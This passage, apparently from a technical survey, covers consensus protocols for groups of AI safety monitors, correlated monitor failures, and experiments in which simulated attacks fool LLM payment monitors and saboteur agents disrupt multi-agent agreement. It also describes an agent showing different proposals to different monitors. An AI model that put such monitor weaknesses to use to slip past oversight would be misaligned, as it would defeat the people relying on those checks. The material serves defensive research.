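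Dolev and Reischuk found a protocol for groups of 2t + 1 that uses even fewer messages but takes one round longer. Suppose G broadcasts to A, B, C and D, who form two pairs, A with B and C with D. After the first round, the monitors send only "halt" votes, and silence counts as "continue". The first time a monitor receives "halt" with a valid chain of signatures, it signs the vote and sends it to both members of the other pair. This takes at most 4 + 8 = 12 messages. To include E and F, each of the five can report the result to both of them, and they follow the majority.

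| Protocol, n = 7 and t = 2 | Rounds | Messages for one vote | Messages for all seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral messages | 3 | 156 | 1,092 |
| Signature chains, no failures | 3 | 36 | 252 |
| Core of five, then the other two | 5 | 22 | 154 |
| Lower bound without signatures | – | 6 | – |
| Lower bound with signatures | – | 4 | – |

The last column has no lower bounds because the bounds apply to a single broadcast. Turning a protocol for a joint verdict into a broadcast takes only six extra messages here, so a joint verdict needs at least the broadcast minimum minus six. For a group this small, that number is too low to rule out any protocol.

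The gap between protocols and lower bounds matters more in large groups. Suppose 10,000 monitors must tolerate ten compromised ones. Signature chains take about 100 million messages for one vote. Dolev and Strong reduce this by appointing t + 1 relays, so at least one is correct. The relays write to everyone, but the other monitors write only to the relays. This adds a round and cuts the total to about 230,000 messages, which is of order nt. That is still well above the lower bound of about 5,000.

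Dolev and Reischuk closed this gap, up to a constant factor. In their protocol, a core of 2t + 1 monitors agrees first and signs the result. The remaining monitors form small trees, and the core sends the signed result to the root of each tree. The root passes it to the tree's members, collects their signatures as receipts and sends these to the core. The core then contacts only the parts of the tree whose receipts are missing. A compromised root can withhold the result but can't forge receipts, so each attack causes only limited extra traffic.

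### From messages to bits

If the seven monitors broadcast all their votes at once, they can bundle everything they send to the same recipient in a round. Both oral messages and signature chains then take at most 42 messages per round, or 126 in three rounds. But each third-round message in the oral-messages algorithm contains 20 reports, so comparing the load on a network requires counting bits rather than messages.

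The number of messages in signature chains grows with the square of the group's size, but the total number of bits grows with the cube because a message can carry up to t + 1 signatures (Momose and Ren, 2020, *Optimal Communication Complexity of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*).

The length of the verdict also counts. A monitor that votes to halt an agent may attach its evidence, such as a log of what the agent did. If a hundred monitors broadcast a one-megabyte report by signature chains and relay it in full, they send 9,801 copies, or almost ten gigabytes. In August 2026, Dufay, Paramonov and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement*, gave a deterministic synchronous protocol that needs only order

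n × (L + fκ)

bits. L is the length of the report in bits, f is the number of monitors that actually fail, and κ is the length of a signature or a hash, a short fingerprint of a longer text. A typical κ is 256 bits. The protocol tolerates any compromised minority and takes order f + log n rounds.

The protocol saves bits by encoding the report into pieces, any quarter of which are enough to rebuild it. Each monitor passes on one piece, with a short proof that it belongs to the agreed report. If the report is L bits long and n monitors each send a piece of about L/n bits to n recipients, the total is on the order of nL bits, about as much as sending each monitor the whole report once.

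The formula adds the terms for L and f, so each failure adds the same amount of traffic however long the report is. With a hundred monitors, that amount is about 3 kilobytes, leaving out constant factors. Thirty-three failures add about 100 kilobytes, compared with the 100 megabytes that a one-megabyte report requires. If the report is just "halt" or "continue", L is a single bit and nearly all the traffic comes from failures and signatures. The two terms are equal when L is fκ, which is about one kilobyte for 33 failures.

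Dufay and colleagues cite a lower bound of order n + tL + tf. If t is a fixed share of the group, their protocol matches this bound except for the factor κ. If t is much smaller than n, a second protocol replaces nL with roughly tL. The monitors first send hashes of their reports to a core group. The core can adopt a report only if all but order t of the monitors already have it, so only a small share still need the full text. This protocol requires t < n/9.

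The guarantee is less useful for monitors that write their own reports. Validity applies only if all correct monitors start with the same value, and seven language models will hardly ever produce identical reports. If they all propose different texts, the protocol may return a default value that contains no evidence. The group can avoid this by using the protocol to broadcast a single monitor's report.

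If the others don't need to read the report straight away, the group can save more by agreeing only on its hash. A compromised author could then publish a hash and withhold the report. Lewis-Pye describes how Narwhal, a system for blockchains, prevents this. Everyone who receives a block of data signs a receipt, and t + 1 receipts prove that at least one correct participant has the block and can supply it. In the running example, three receipts would be enough.

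### Matching the bound with signatures

In 1992, Berman, Garay and Perry matched the quadratic bound without signatures, using a protocol that needs order n² bits and works whenever n is greater than 3t. With signatures, a group can tolerate any compromised minority, but for decades every known deterministic protocol for t between n/3 and n/2 needed at least order n³ bits, until Momose and Ren published two in 2020 that needed fewer.

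Both use the recursion of Berman, Garay and Perry. The group splits into two halves, which take turns reaching a verdict and reporting it to everyone. If fewer than half of all monitors are compromised, the same is true of at least one of the halves, so at least one of the two verdicts is sound. Before each half's turn, the whole group checks whether it already agrees, as in phase-king, so a second half with too many compromised monitors can't overturn an agreement reached through a sound first half. Each half reaches its verdict by the same procedure, splitting again until the groups are very small. Two groups of n/2 monitors together send half as many messages as one group of n, so the total is at most n² + n²/2 + n²/4 and so on, which is less than twice the number sent at the first level.

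The check is the difficult part, because monitors must show each other proof that a verdict has enough votes, and the proof contains a signature from each voter. If they sent it to everyone in full, communication would be cubic again. Momose and Ren's first protocol compresses the proof with *threshold signatures*, which combine many signatures into one of ordinary length. The protocol works with any compromised minority, but a trusted dealer has to create the keys.

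Their second protocol needs only ordinary signatures. Each monitor sends the long proof to a fixed number of neighbours, arranged so that any sufficiently large set of monitors reaches almost all the others. Some correct monitors may miss the proof, but enough receive it to prevent conflicting verdicts. However, the compromised share must stay below one half by a fixed margin ε, and the protocol requires more communication as the margin shrinks. With exactly 2t + 1 monitors, communication is cubic again.

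In November 2026, Dufay and Wattenhofer removed this margin in *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI*. Their protocol uses ordinary signatures and hashes, tolerates any compromised minority, takes order n rounds and needs about κ^1.3 × n^2.3 bits. They wanted to avoid threshold signatures because these need a dealer and their quantum-resistant versions are less mature than those of ordinary signatures.

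One of their ideas is to let accusations replace missing votes in a proof. Suppose two of five monitors, A to E, may be compromised, and a proof for "halt" has three parts:

- A's signed vote to halt.
- B's signed statement that it saw the group divided.
- C's signed accusation that D is compromised.

Correct monitors accuse only compromised ones, so either C or D is compromised. That leaves at most one compromised monitor between A and B. If A is correct, at least one correct monitor voted to halt. If B is correct, the correct monitors were divided, and validity allows either verdict. "Halt" is therefore allowed in both cases, although only one monitor voted for it.

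| Protocol | Signatures | Compromised monitors tolerated | Bits, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature chains | ordinary | t < n/2 | κn³ |
| Momose and Ren, first | threshold, with a trusted dealer | t < n/2 | κn² |
| Momose and Ren, second | ordinary | t ≤ (1/2 − ε)n | κn² |
| Dufay and Wattenhofer | ordinary | t < n/2 | κ^1.3 × n^2.3 |

For a thousand monitors and 256-bit signatures, the last formula gives about 1/23 of the cubic communication, but it leaves out constant factors that could be large. Nobody has shown whether ordinary signatures can lower the exponent from 2.3 to 2 whenever fewer than half the monitors are compromised. It is also unknown whether the factor κ is necessary, because Dolev and Reischuk's bound counts messages rather than bits, and Momose and Ren leave open whether most messages could go unsigned.

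*Byzantine Consensus is Θ(n^2)* (2022) shows that the quadratic bound can also be matched when delays are uncertain. The count then includes only messages sent after delays settle. Dufay and colleagues note that no protocol can limit the number of messages sent before that.

### Random committees

The proof of the t² bound requires the adversary to know in advance which monitors will write to A. If the monitors make random choices, a small committee can decide for all of them. *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest version. A public random number selects the committee, its members run any agreement protocol among themselves and send their results to the other monitors, and every monitor adopts the committee's majority result.

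Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 monitors are compromised. A deterministic protocol must send at least 2.25 million messages in some run. A committee of 100 needs about a million messages to inform the other monitors, plus at most 9,900 for each round of discussion among its members. But there is roughly a 1 in 50,000 chance that half or more of the committee is compromised, in which case the compromised members may be able to impose a false verdict. A committee of 200 reduces this risk to a few in a billion but needs about twice as many messages to inform the others.

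This works only if the adversary has chosen its victims before the draw. An adaptive adversary can wait for the result and corrupt the committee. To prevent this, each monitor can draw its own lot with a secret key. A monitor that is chosen reveals this only when it sends its vote, along with a proof that others can check. The adversary then learns who is on the committee too late to stop the vote. It could still corrupt a monitor that has just voted "halt" and use that monitor's place on the committee to send "continue" in the same round.

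In Chen and Micali's solution, used in the blockchain Algorand, monitors erase the key for each round as soon as they have voted. Abraham and colleagues avoid the need for erasure by holding a separate draw for each verdict. A monitor drawn to vote "halt" is no more likely than any other to be drawn to vote "continue", so the adversary gains nothing by corrupting it. Their synchronous protocol finishes in a constant expected number of rounds, provided the share of compromised monitors is below one half by a fixed margin. It requires a list of public keys and has a very small chance of failing.

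All these protocols assume that the adversary can't withdraw a message once a monitor has sent it. Abraham and colleagues prove that without this assumption, even randomised protocols need on the order of t² messages on average. An attacker who controls the network equipment could see a message leave, corrupt its sender and delete the message before it arrives. The attacker picks a monitor at random and blocks the first t/2 messages addressed to it in this way. If the group sends too few messages, the chosen monitor probably receives none and may reach a different verdict from the rest.

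Committees save messages only if they are much smaller than the group. Abraham and colleagues recommend the ordinary quadratic protocol when the group is no larger than the committee would be. Seven monitors should therefore all take part, and together they would send at most 126 bundled messages per verdict.

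## Monitors that fail together

Every bound so far depends on t, the largest number of monitors that may fail, which is easy to misjudge when failures are linked. If each of the seven monitors fails in 1 percent of cases, independently of the others, three or more fail together in only about 1 in 30,000 cases, so t = 2 looks safe. But if A, B and C run the same language model or read the same document, whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other two. If the three always fail together, a triple failure happens in 1 percent of cases, about 300 times as often.

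Junqueira and Marzullo (2003), in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, point out that a single limit on the number of failures, t, suits components that fail independently and with equal probability. Computers that share a room or a faulty program don't fail that way. An operator could allow for this by raising t to 3, but without signatures the group would then need ten monitors instead of seven. The operator would also be preparing for many very unlikely combinations of failures, such as D, F and G failing at once for three unrelated reasons.

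Monitors can fail together without being compromised. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) calls a monitor *fooled* if it runs its intended program but returns a wrong verdict, either because someone manipulated its input or because it made a mistake. Earlier sections counted such a monitor as correct because it follows the protocol. This section counts it as failed, which makes sense only if the safety question has a right answer.

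### Listing the sets that may fail together

A *fail-prone system* is a list of the sets of monitors that may fail together. In any run, the monitors that fail must all belong to one set on the list, but the whole set need not fail. An operator can draw up the list with one set for each base model, document or tool, containing the monitors that use it. Suppose monitors A, B and C run one model, D and E run another, and F and G each run their own. If only one model may fail at a time, the list is {A, B, C}, {D, E}, {F} and {G}. A limit of t failures is the special case in which the list contains every set of t monitors.

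The usual limits on group size carry over to such lists. The requirement that n exceed 2t becomes the condition that no two listed sets together contain all the monitors, and the 3t + 1 threshold becomes the condition that no three do. If three listed sets covered the group, they could take the places of A, B and C in the argument about three monitors and one liar. In the example, the three largest sets together contain only six of the seven monitors, so the group can agree without signatures even though three of its members may fail together.

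*Multivalued Consensus* (Mizrahi and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a one-round exchange that shows how the stricter condition prevents conflicting verdicts. Every monitor sends its verdict to all. A monitor accepts a verdict if one listed set contains everyone who did not send it that verdict, and otherwise it accepts none. Suppose D accepts "halt" and F accepts "continue". Then one listed set contains everyone who did not send D "halt", another contains everyone who did not send F "continue", and another contains all the faulty monitors. Under the stricter condition, these three sets can't cover the group, so some correct monitor must have sent "halt" to D and "continue" to F. This is impossible because correct monitors send everyone the same verdict. Broadcast with signature chains needs neither condition and works with any list.

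A *kernel* is a group of monitors that no listed set fully contains, so at least one of its members is always correct. Matching messages from a kernel replace the t + 1 matching messages that earlier protocols relied on. In the example, A and D form a kernel because they run different models. A, B and C do not form one, so matching verdicts from A and D can be better evidence than matching verdicts from A, B and C.

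### Three models on three sources

Zanolini analyses a grid of nine monitors in which three models each check three sources of evidence. One model and one source may fail at the same time. The table shows what happens if model 1 and source 1 fail.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| Model 2 | fooled | correct | correct |
| Model 3 | fooled | correct | correct |

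When five of the nine monitors are wrong, no approval threshold can both stop harmful actions and let harmless ones through. If those five approve a harmful action, it passes a majority vote, and stopping it would require a threshold of at least six. But the same five could instead refuse a harmless action, leaving only four monitors to approve it, so the threshold could be no higher than four.

Giving some monitors more weight doesn't help. The list has nine sets, one for each combination of a model and a source, and each monitor belongs to five of them. The average set therefore holds five ninths of the total weight, so at least one set holds that much or more. The threshold would have to exceed that set's weight, but the monitors outside it hold at most four ninths of the total, so they couldn't reach the threshold on their own.

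The gateway can avoid the problem by running an action only if the monitors that approve it form a kernel. The five fooled monitors don't form one, because they all belong to one listed set. The four correct monitors cover two models and two sources, and they form a kernel because every listed set leaves out at least one of them. Three approvals are enough if they come from monitors with three different models and three different sources.

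In a larger grid, the ordinary vote works again. If four models are each run on four sources, one bad model and one bad source compromise seven of the sixteen monitors, and the other nine are a majority.

### When one round is enough

Under the kernel rule, each monitor sends a signed verdict to the gateway, which acts as soon as the monitors behind one verdict form a kernel. This takes one round, with no messages between monitors. The rule is reliable as long as the check is factual and all monitors see the same proposal. A check is factual if it has a right answer that every correct monitor eventually gives. One example is checking whether a payment's amount matches the order.

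Every kernel contains a correct monitor, so if all the monitors in a kernel report the same answer, that answer is right. If no two listed sets together cover the group, the correct monitors always form a kernel themselves, so a kernel eventually reports the right answer. If two listed sets did cover the group, the gateway could receive the same signed verdicts for a harmful action as for a harmless one, and no rule could get both cases right, even with a known limit on message delay.

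If any two of seven monitors may fail, three matching verdicts are enough. If the gateway waited for four, the group could tolerate three failures. Any number of gateways can each collect the signed verdicts and reach the same answer without consulting each other. Message delays can make one gateway wait longer than another but can't make it accept a wrong answer. Some checks need only one monitor, because its verdict comes with proof that anyone can verify, such as a signed order that names a different recipient from the one the agent wants to pay.

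Judgement calls are harder because correct monitors can disagree. Zanolini gives the example of deciding whether an email is appropriate. Suppose monitors A, B and C approve it, and D, E and F do not. Each group is large enough to count as a kernel. If one site hears from A, B and C first and another hears from D, E and F first, the two sites act on opposite verdicts.

The same thing can happen with a factual check if the agent shows different versions of a proposal to different monitors. It might send one acceptable invoice to A, B and C and another to D, E and F. Each invoice would get three approvals, and both would be paid. A single gateway can prevent this by accepting one copy of the proposal and forwarding it to every monitor.

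Where that is impossible, or the check is a judgement call, the group needs one of the consensus protocols from the earlier sections, and no three listed sets may together include every monitor. Alternatively, each monitor can sign only one verdict per action, and the sites can wait for approval from everyone outside some listed set. If any two of seven monitors can fail, that means five approvals. As with the groups of five in phase-king, two sites then can't accept conflicting versions. But if the correct monitors are divided, neither side might get five approvals, and the action would stay blocked. The nine-monitor grid is too small for either method, because three listed sets, one for each model, include all nine monitors. Four models on four sources would be enough.

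### Rounds and messages under a list

The t + 1 bound also has a counterpart for lists of which monitors can fail together. Junqueira and Marzullo prove that the worst case depends on the smallest part of the group that could solve the problem alone. If monitors can only crash, a single kernel, a set of monitors of which at least one always survives, can run the protocol while the rest of the group listens. The worst case then takes as many rounds as the smallest kernel has members, or one fewer if that kernel is the whole group.

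The paper's example has six computers. Four are in one room and fail together, and two more reliable ones are elsewhere. Up to five may crash, so a protocol based only on this maximum, t, takes five rounds. But the two reliable computers and one from the room never all crash in the same run, so these three can run the protocol for all six in three rounds.

When failures are limited only by a number t, crashes and lies require the same number of rounds in the worst case. The number of rounds can differ when a list specifies which monitors may fail together. For example, among five monitors, A to E, any two of A, B and C may fail together, or D alone, or E alone. If monitors can only crash, two rounds are enough because A and D form a kernel, since they can't both fail. If monitors can lie, all five have to run the protocol so that no three listed sets cover all the participants, and the worst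 case takes three rounds. Using only the number of failures, t = 2, would require seven monitors and wrongly suggest that these five can't reach agreement.

Junqueira and Marzullo's protocol for lying monitors is a version of the oral messages algorithm. It takes one more round than the number of monitors in the largest listed set, so the seven monitors with four models need four rounds. They can be faster if only one monitor for each model takes part, such as A, D, F and G. At most one of these four can fail, so they can use the two-round protocol for four monitors while B, C and E listen. But the verdict then ignores whatever B, C and E found.

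Lists can also make agreement more expensive in messages. The protocols for long reports in the previous section save traffic by having each monitor pass on a small piece. This works because a large group always contains many correct members if at most t monitors fail. Under a list, a large group may contain only a few, and each of them must then send more. In August 2026, Mizrahi and Wattenhofer proved that some lists force a group to send on the order of

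L × n^(1 + 1/d)

bits to agree on a report of L bits, where d is a number such that no d listed sets cover the group. With a plain limit on the number of failures, order L × n is enough for long reports. For d = 3 and a thousand monitors, the difference is a factor of ten, leaving out constants.

These lists are special constructions from geometry. In one with fourteen monitors, seven of them form groups of three, and any two groups share a member. Each set on the list contains every monitor outside one group, so up to eleven of the fourteen may fail together. Because any two groups share a member, no two sets on the list cover all fourteen monitors. An operator whose monitors share models and documents is unlikely to end up with such a list.

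The result also applies only to long inputs, so it doesn't increase the communication needed for a one-word verdict. In synchronous systems, it covers only protocols that never fail. Monitors that accept a tiny risk of error can compare short hashes of their reports instead. In asynchronous systems, it covers only protocols in which monitors stop sending messages once they have decided. For single-bit verdicts, Mizrahi and Wattenhofer note that the best known deterministic protocols that never fail need order n³ bits when no three listed sets cover the group, but only order n² when fewer than a third of the monitors can fail. Both amounts are trivial for seven or nine monitors.

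### Twelve monitors checking payments

In October 2026, Zanolini reported experiments testing which AI monitors fail together. An agent proposed payments, and twelve monitors approved or rejected them. Each monitor paired one of four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) with one of three sources: the supplier's invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's web portal. Each source alone was enough to check a payment. In most tests, a simulated attacker tried to get a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one blocked.

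Zanolini pre-registered the main hypotheses and the criteria for passing before running any model. The pilot study put every set of monitors that attacks had reliably fooled on a single list. Together, two of these sets included all twelve monitors, so according to the classical theory no rule could stop every fraud and still let every correct payment through. The larger study stopped at this point, as the plan required.

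A single list of monitors that could fail together seemed to be the wrong model, because the sets differed by type of error. Monitors that wrongly approved a fraud together had always read the same source. Sets that wrongly blocked a correct payment were larger, with eight to ten members, and included monitors from every source. The two sets that covered the group could both block payments, but neither could approve a fraud.

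Zanolini therefore uses one list for the sets of monitors that may wrongly approve and another for those that may wrongly refuse. A rule that always decides correctly exists exactly when a set from one list combined with a set from the other never covers the whole group. Otherwise, the same monitors could be the only ones to approve a correct payment in one case and a fraud in another, and the gateway couldn't tell the two cases apart. This condition is weaker than the classical one. For example, if any one of four monitors may wrongly approve and any two may wrongly refuse, requiring two approvals works, even though two pairs that may wrongly refuse can cover the group, which the classical condition forbids.

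A new pre-registered study tested this idea on 6,560 cases. Wrong approvals again depended on which sources the monitors had read. In 99.9 percent of the fraud cases, all the monitors that wrongly approved had read the same source. This suggests paying only if the approving monitors have read at least two different sources. The table compares this rule with rules that count votes, each tuned on one half of the attacks and tested on the other.

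| Rule for approving a payment | Correct payments blocked | Frauds approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers read at least two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Votes weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| At least 7 of 12 approve | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| All 12 approve | 99.3% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the correct payments in this comparison were under attack, so the figures don't show how often each rule would block payments in ordinary use. The advantage of counting sources fell to between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points in four further tests, which left attacks aimed at one of the models out of the tuning data. In three of them, it was below the five points that Zanolini had set as the smallest useful gain.

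The pre-registered worst-case test failed. One attack made ten of the twelve monitors refuse correct payments, and the two that still approved them had both read the invoice. A false invoice could lead the same two to approve a fraud, so no rule for these twelve monitors can withstand every attack in the study. Zanolini reports this as a negative result, as the plan required.

A secondary test, also pre-registered, added a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, which is an ordinary program that compares a payment's details with the company's record. It still approved correct payments under the attack that had broken the group of twelve, so the approvers had again read two sources. With the engine, the worst-case condition held for all the measured attacks. Counting sources blocked 0.6 percent of correct payments, compared with 5.8 percent for the best rule that counts votes.

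In the nine-monitor grid, monitors that shared a source tended to fail together, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but sharing a model had almost no correlation with failing together (0.01). Adding a source was therefore more useful than adding a model for stopping fraud in this task. The choice of model mattered more for wrong refusals. All 38 attacks designed to block correct payments made Ministral refuse at least half of those payments, but none made Gemma refuse that many.

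Two parts of the work were not pre-registered: the pilot's division of failures into wrong approvals and wrong refusals, which the later study tested on new data, and all runs on larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the larger-model runs, wrong approvals again stayed within one source. But a group of Opus and Astra did equally well with ordinary voting, as long as the rule didn't require all three sources. With DeepSeek alone, even the best rule blocked about a third of correct payments. Counting sources seems to help when attacks can make some monitors refuse correct payments but not others.

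The payments were fictional, and the three sources were independent by design. Two sources that draw on the same database would count as one, and an attacker who controls two independent sources can defeat the rule. Zanolini also concedes that if every source were a table with the same fields, three rule engines could do the job without a language model. Models are needed to read documents that a simple program can't and to make judgement calls, but the study didn't test judgement calls.

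Even a list based on measurements can be incomplete. When Zanolini repeated 18 attacks from the pilot on new payments, one attack fooled a combination of monitors that was not within any set on the later study's list. A guarantee based on a list does not hold when this happens. Here the three monitors that the attack did not fool had read three different sources, so the two-source rule still let the payments through.

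## Experiments with language-model agents that must agree

In the protocols described so far, a program decides what each monitor sends, when it changes its verdict and when it stops. If the monitor uses a language model, the model only supplies the initial vote. But many systems leave these decisions to the models, which write their own messages, read each other's arguments and judge whether the group has agreed. No theorem gives the number of rounds such a group needs, so researchers have to measure it.

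### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* tests whether a group of agents can settle on one number, an easy task because they have no reason to prefer any number over another. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent proposes a number with a short justification, sees the other proposals and votes on whether to stop. The run ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, and fails if that hasn't happened after 50 rounds. An agreement is valid only if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

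The groups had 4, 8 or 16 agents, all running either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small models that anyone can download. Fewer than half of the first 600 runs succeeded, even though none included *saboteurs*, agents instructed to prevent agreement.

| Runs without saboteurs | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible saboteurs | 59.1% |
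| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention them | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

Most groups that failed ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong value. Warning agents about saboteurs when there were none lowered the larger model's success rate by 16 points and doubled the time it took to agree. Larger groups did worse, as they did in *AgentsNet* (2025), a set of coordination tasks in which agents can write only to their neighbours in a network.

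The researchers then added one to four real saboteurs to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each combination 25 times. A saboteur could propose any number and lie about its reasons, but it had to send everyone the same message. A single saboteur made the success rate collapse. Saboteurs rarely got the group to accept a wrong value and mostly kept it from finishing. The stopping rule made this easier, because if four saboteurs among twelve agents always vote to continue, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round.

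A fixed program would do far better. Without saboteurs, every agent could adopt the smallest number proposed in round one, and the group would be finished. If up to five of sixteen agents may be compromised, the t + 1 protocols bring the honest ones to a common number in six rounds, even against equivocation. (No program could guarantee the study's strict validity against saboteurs. If all agents start with different numbers, a saboteur can pose as an honest agent, and the group may pick its number.)

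The agents had no such program to follow. Their prompt told them to look at what most agents were proposing and to choose a value that would help the group agree. When the proposed values are scattered, there may be no most common value, and one agent may move towards the average while another waits for a value to repeat. In the prompt that warned of saboteurs, one line required all agents to propose the same value to win, while another required this only of the honest agents. An agent that took the first line literally would never vote to stop while a saboteur proposed a different value.

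The experiment therefore shows that these two models often fail to improvise a common procedure. It does not test monitors that all run the same agreement software and use a model only to choose their first vote. Choosing between "halt" and "continue" may also be easier than choosing among 51 numbers, because two options and an odd number of votes always produce a majority that the others can join.

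### Labels that split a group

Newer small models did better on a related task. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In one game, the group had 20 rounds to give at least three quarters of its votes to one leader. In another, it had to vote members out until only a few remained. Each agent could write to only two others per round.

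Groups whose agents did not know each other's model family succeeded in 96 percent of runs. When every agent saw the others' families, success fell to 81 percent, and the groups needed on average 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more text. Agents sided with others that had the same label, although nothing in the task rewarded this. They still did this when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, so they were following the labels rather than recognising a similar writing style.

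The 96 percent is not directly comparable with the 41.6 percent in the number game, because electing a leader requires only three quarters of the votes and any candidate is acceptable. The effect of labels still matters for groups that mix models to avoid shared errors. A gateway that counts how many different models or sources support an action needs a record of which ones each monitor uses, but it can keep that information out of the models' prompts.

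### Leaving part of the work to code

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) repeated the number game with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Each run lasted a fixed number of rounds, and any common number counted as success. Some saboteurs pushed the numbers down and others pushed them up. In theory, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven saboteurs, because tolerating seven requires 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 agents in total. These agents failed with far fewer saboteurs than that, and extra rounds did not help.

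| Length of run | No saboteurs | 2 saboteurs | 6 saboteurs | 9 saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 70% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| 20 rounds | 80% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 rounds | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the ups and downs with two saboteurs may be chance.

Anand and Pappas then put a simple filter in front of each model. It sorts the proposed numbers and removes as many from each end as there are saboteurs, and the model sees only the rest. Success rose to about 100 percent within ten rounds. The operator doesn't need to know the exact number of saboteurs. With the filter set for six, groups with zero, two or four saboteurs succeeded in every run, while unfiltered groups succeeded in 60, 30 and 20 percent of runs. Since the filter helped even when every model was honest, part of the difficulty was probably the spread of the numbers.

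The filter also worked with more saboteurs than the theory allows, but these saboteurs were easy to catch because they proposed extreme values and did not know that a filter existed. Anand and Pappas note that a saboteur could get past the filter by staying within the range of the honest values.

When agents answer questions instead of proposing numbers, they can't pick out the bad answers by simple sorting. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) let each agent score the answers it receives, discard up to three that it rates below its own, and revise its answer using the rest. They compared this with an earlier method in which agents report their confidence and rely on the most confident answers. Seven agents discussed 30 common-sense questions for six rounds. Four ran GPT-5, two ran the weaker GPT-4o, and one was a saboteur that always claimed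 full confidence. When all seven could write to each other, the earlier method cut their average accuracy from 69 to 14 percent. With the agents' own scores, it stayed at 69.5 percent, but this protection requires many model calls, 91 for six rounds.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, leave even less to discussion. Several worker models answer a question independently. Evaluator models score every answer on five criteria and exchange their scores once. A program then combines each answer's scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the individual scores, and picks the highest-scoring answer. A minority of false scores has limited influence on this point. In one worked example with eight honest evaluators, the program still chose a correct answer when six dishonest evaluators gave a saboteur's answer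 full marks and all others zero, but it chose the saboteur's answer when there were seven.

This design took about 221 seconds no matter how many agents were compromised. Designs with a leader took longer for each consecutive compromised leader, because the models had to evaluate a new proposal each time. The single exchange of scores relies on a reliable broadcast, which takes several rounds of messages, but those rounds involve only programs, not the language models.

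Jo and Park also report 71 correct answers out of 100, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based designs. They assumed that each leader-based design would adopt the lowest-ranked answer that could still win its vote, and did not run the actual voting. The scores of 64 and 50 are therefore rough estimates of how badly these designs can do, not of how they usually perform.

### When votes stop changing

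Several studies have model judges discuss a question with a known answer and vote after every round. In Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, seven copies of one model each answer a question, such as which of two replies is better, then read each other's reasoning and may change their votes for up to ten rounds. The pattern of votes settled after two to eight rounds, depending on the model and the test. Stopping then lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with continuing to round ten.

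On JudgeBench, one of the tests, the seven judges had largely reached unanimity by round two, either all right or all wrong. Seven matching votes are therefore much weaker evidence after a discussion than before it.

Discussion was more accurate than a simple majority vote in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and test, and less accurate in six. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. Discussion raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 78 to 82 percent on one test, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 82 to 74 percent on another. Hu and colleagues prove that discussion beats voting under certain assumptions, including that judges with the same understanding of a task answer independently. They concede that this assumption may fail if judges copy each other.

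*Debate or Vote* (2025) measured the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell, and on several tests most of the loss came in round two.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 49.4% | 44.9% | 40.5% |
| Arithmetic | 54.0% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| School mathematics | 77.4% | 72.7% | 72.9% |
| Medicine | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
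| Common sense | 82.3% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

The study also repeated the same next round five times to estimate its average outcome. Expected accuracy was about the same as before the round, because roughly as many agents switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Discussion helps more when some agents are much stronger than others. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, the weaker models improved from 43 to 59 percent in three rounds by learning from stronger ones. Three more rounds added only one percentage point.

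*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested groups that combined GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They took an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on school mathematics problems and 4.1 on competition problems. The paper also illustrates why a group may want to continue after it first has a majority. In its example, two of three agents answer 17 and the third gives the correct answer, 13. After they exchange their reasoning, one of the two corrects its mistake, and the majority changes to 13.

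Ruan and colleagues prove that answer quality never declines from round to round, assuming that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test contradicts that assumption. Llama 3.1 8B solved 3 percent of a set of competition problems alone and 54 percent after seeing DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but DeepSeek-R1 had solved 70 percent. Llama therefore saw a correct solution and still gave a wrong answer on at least one problem in seven.

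### Giving in to the majority

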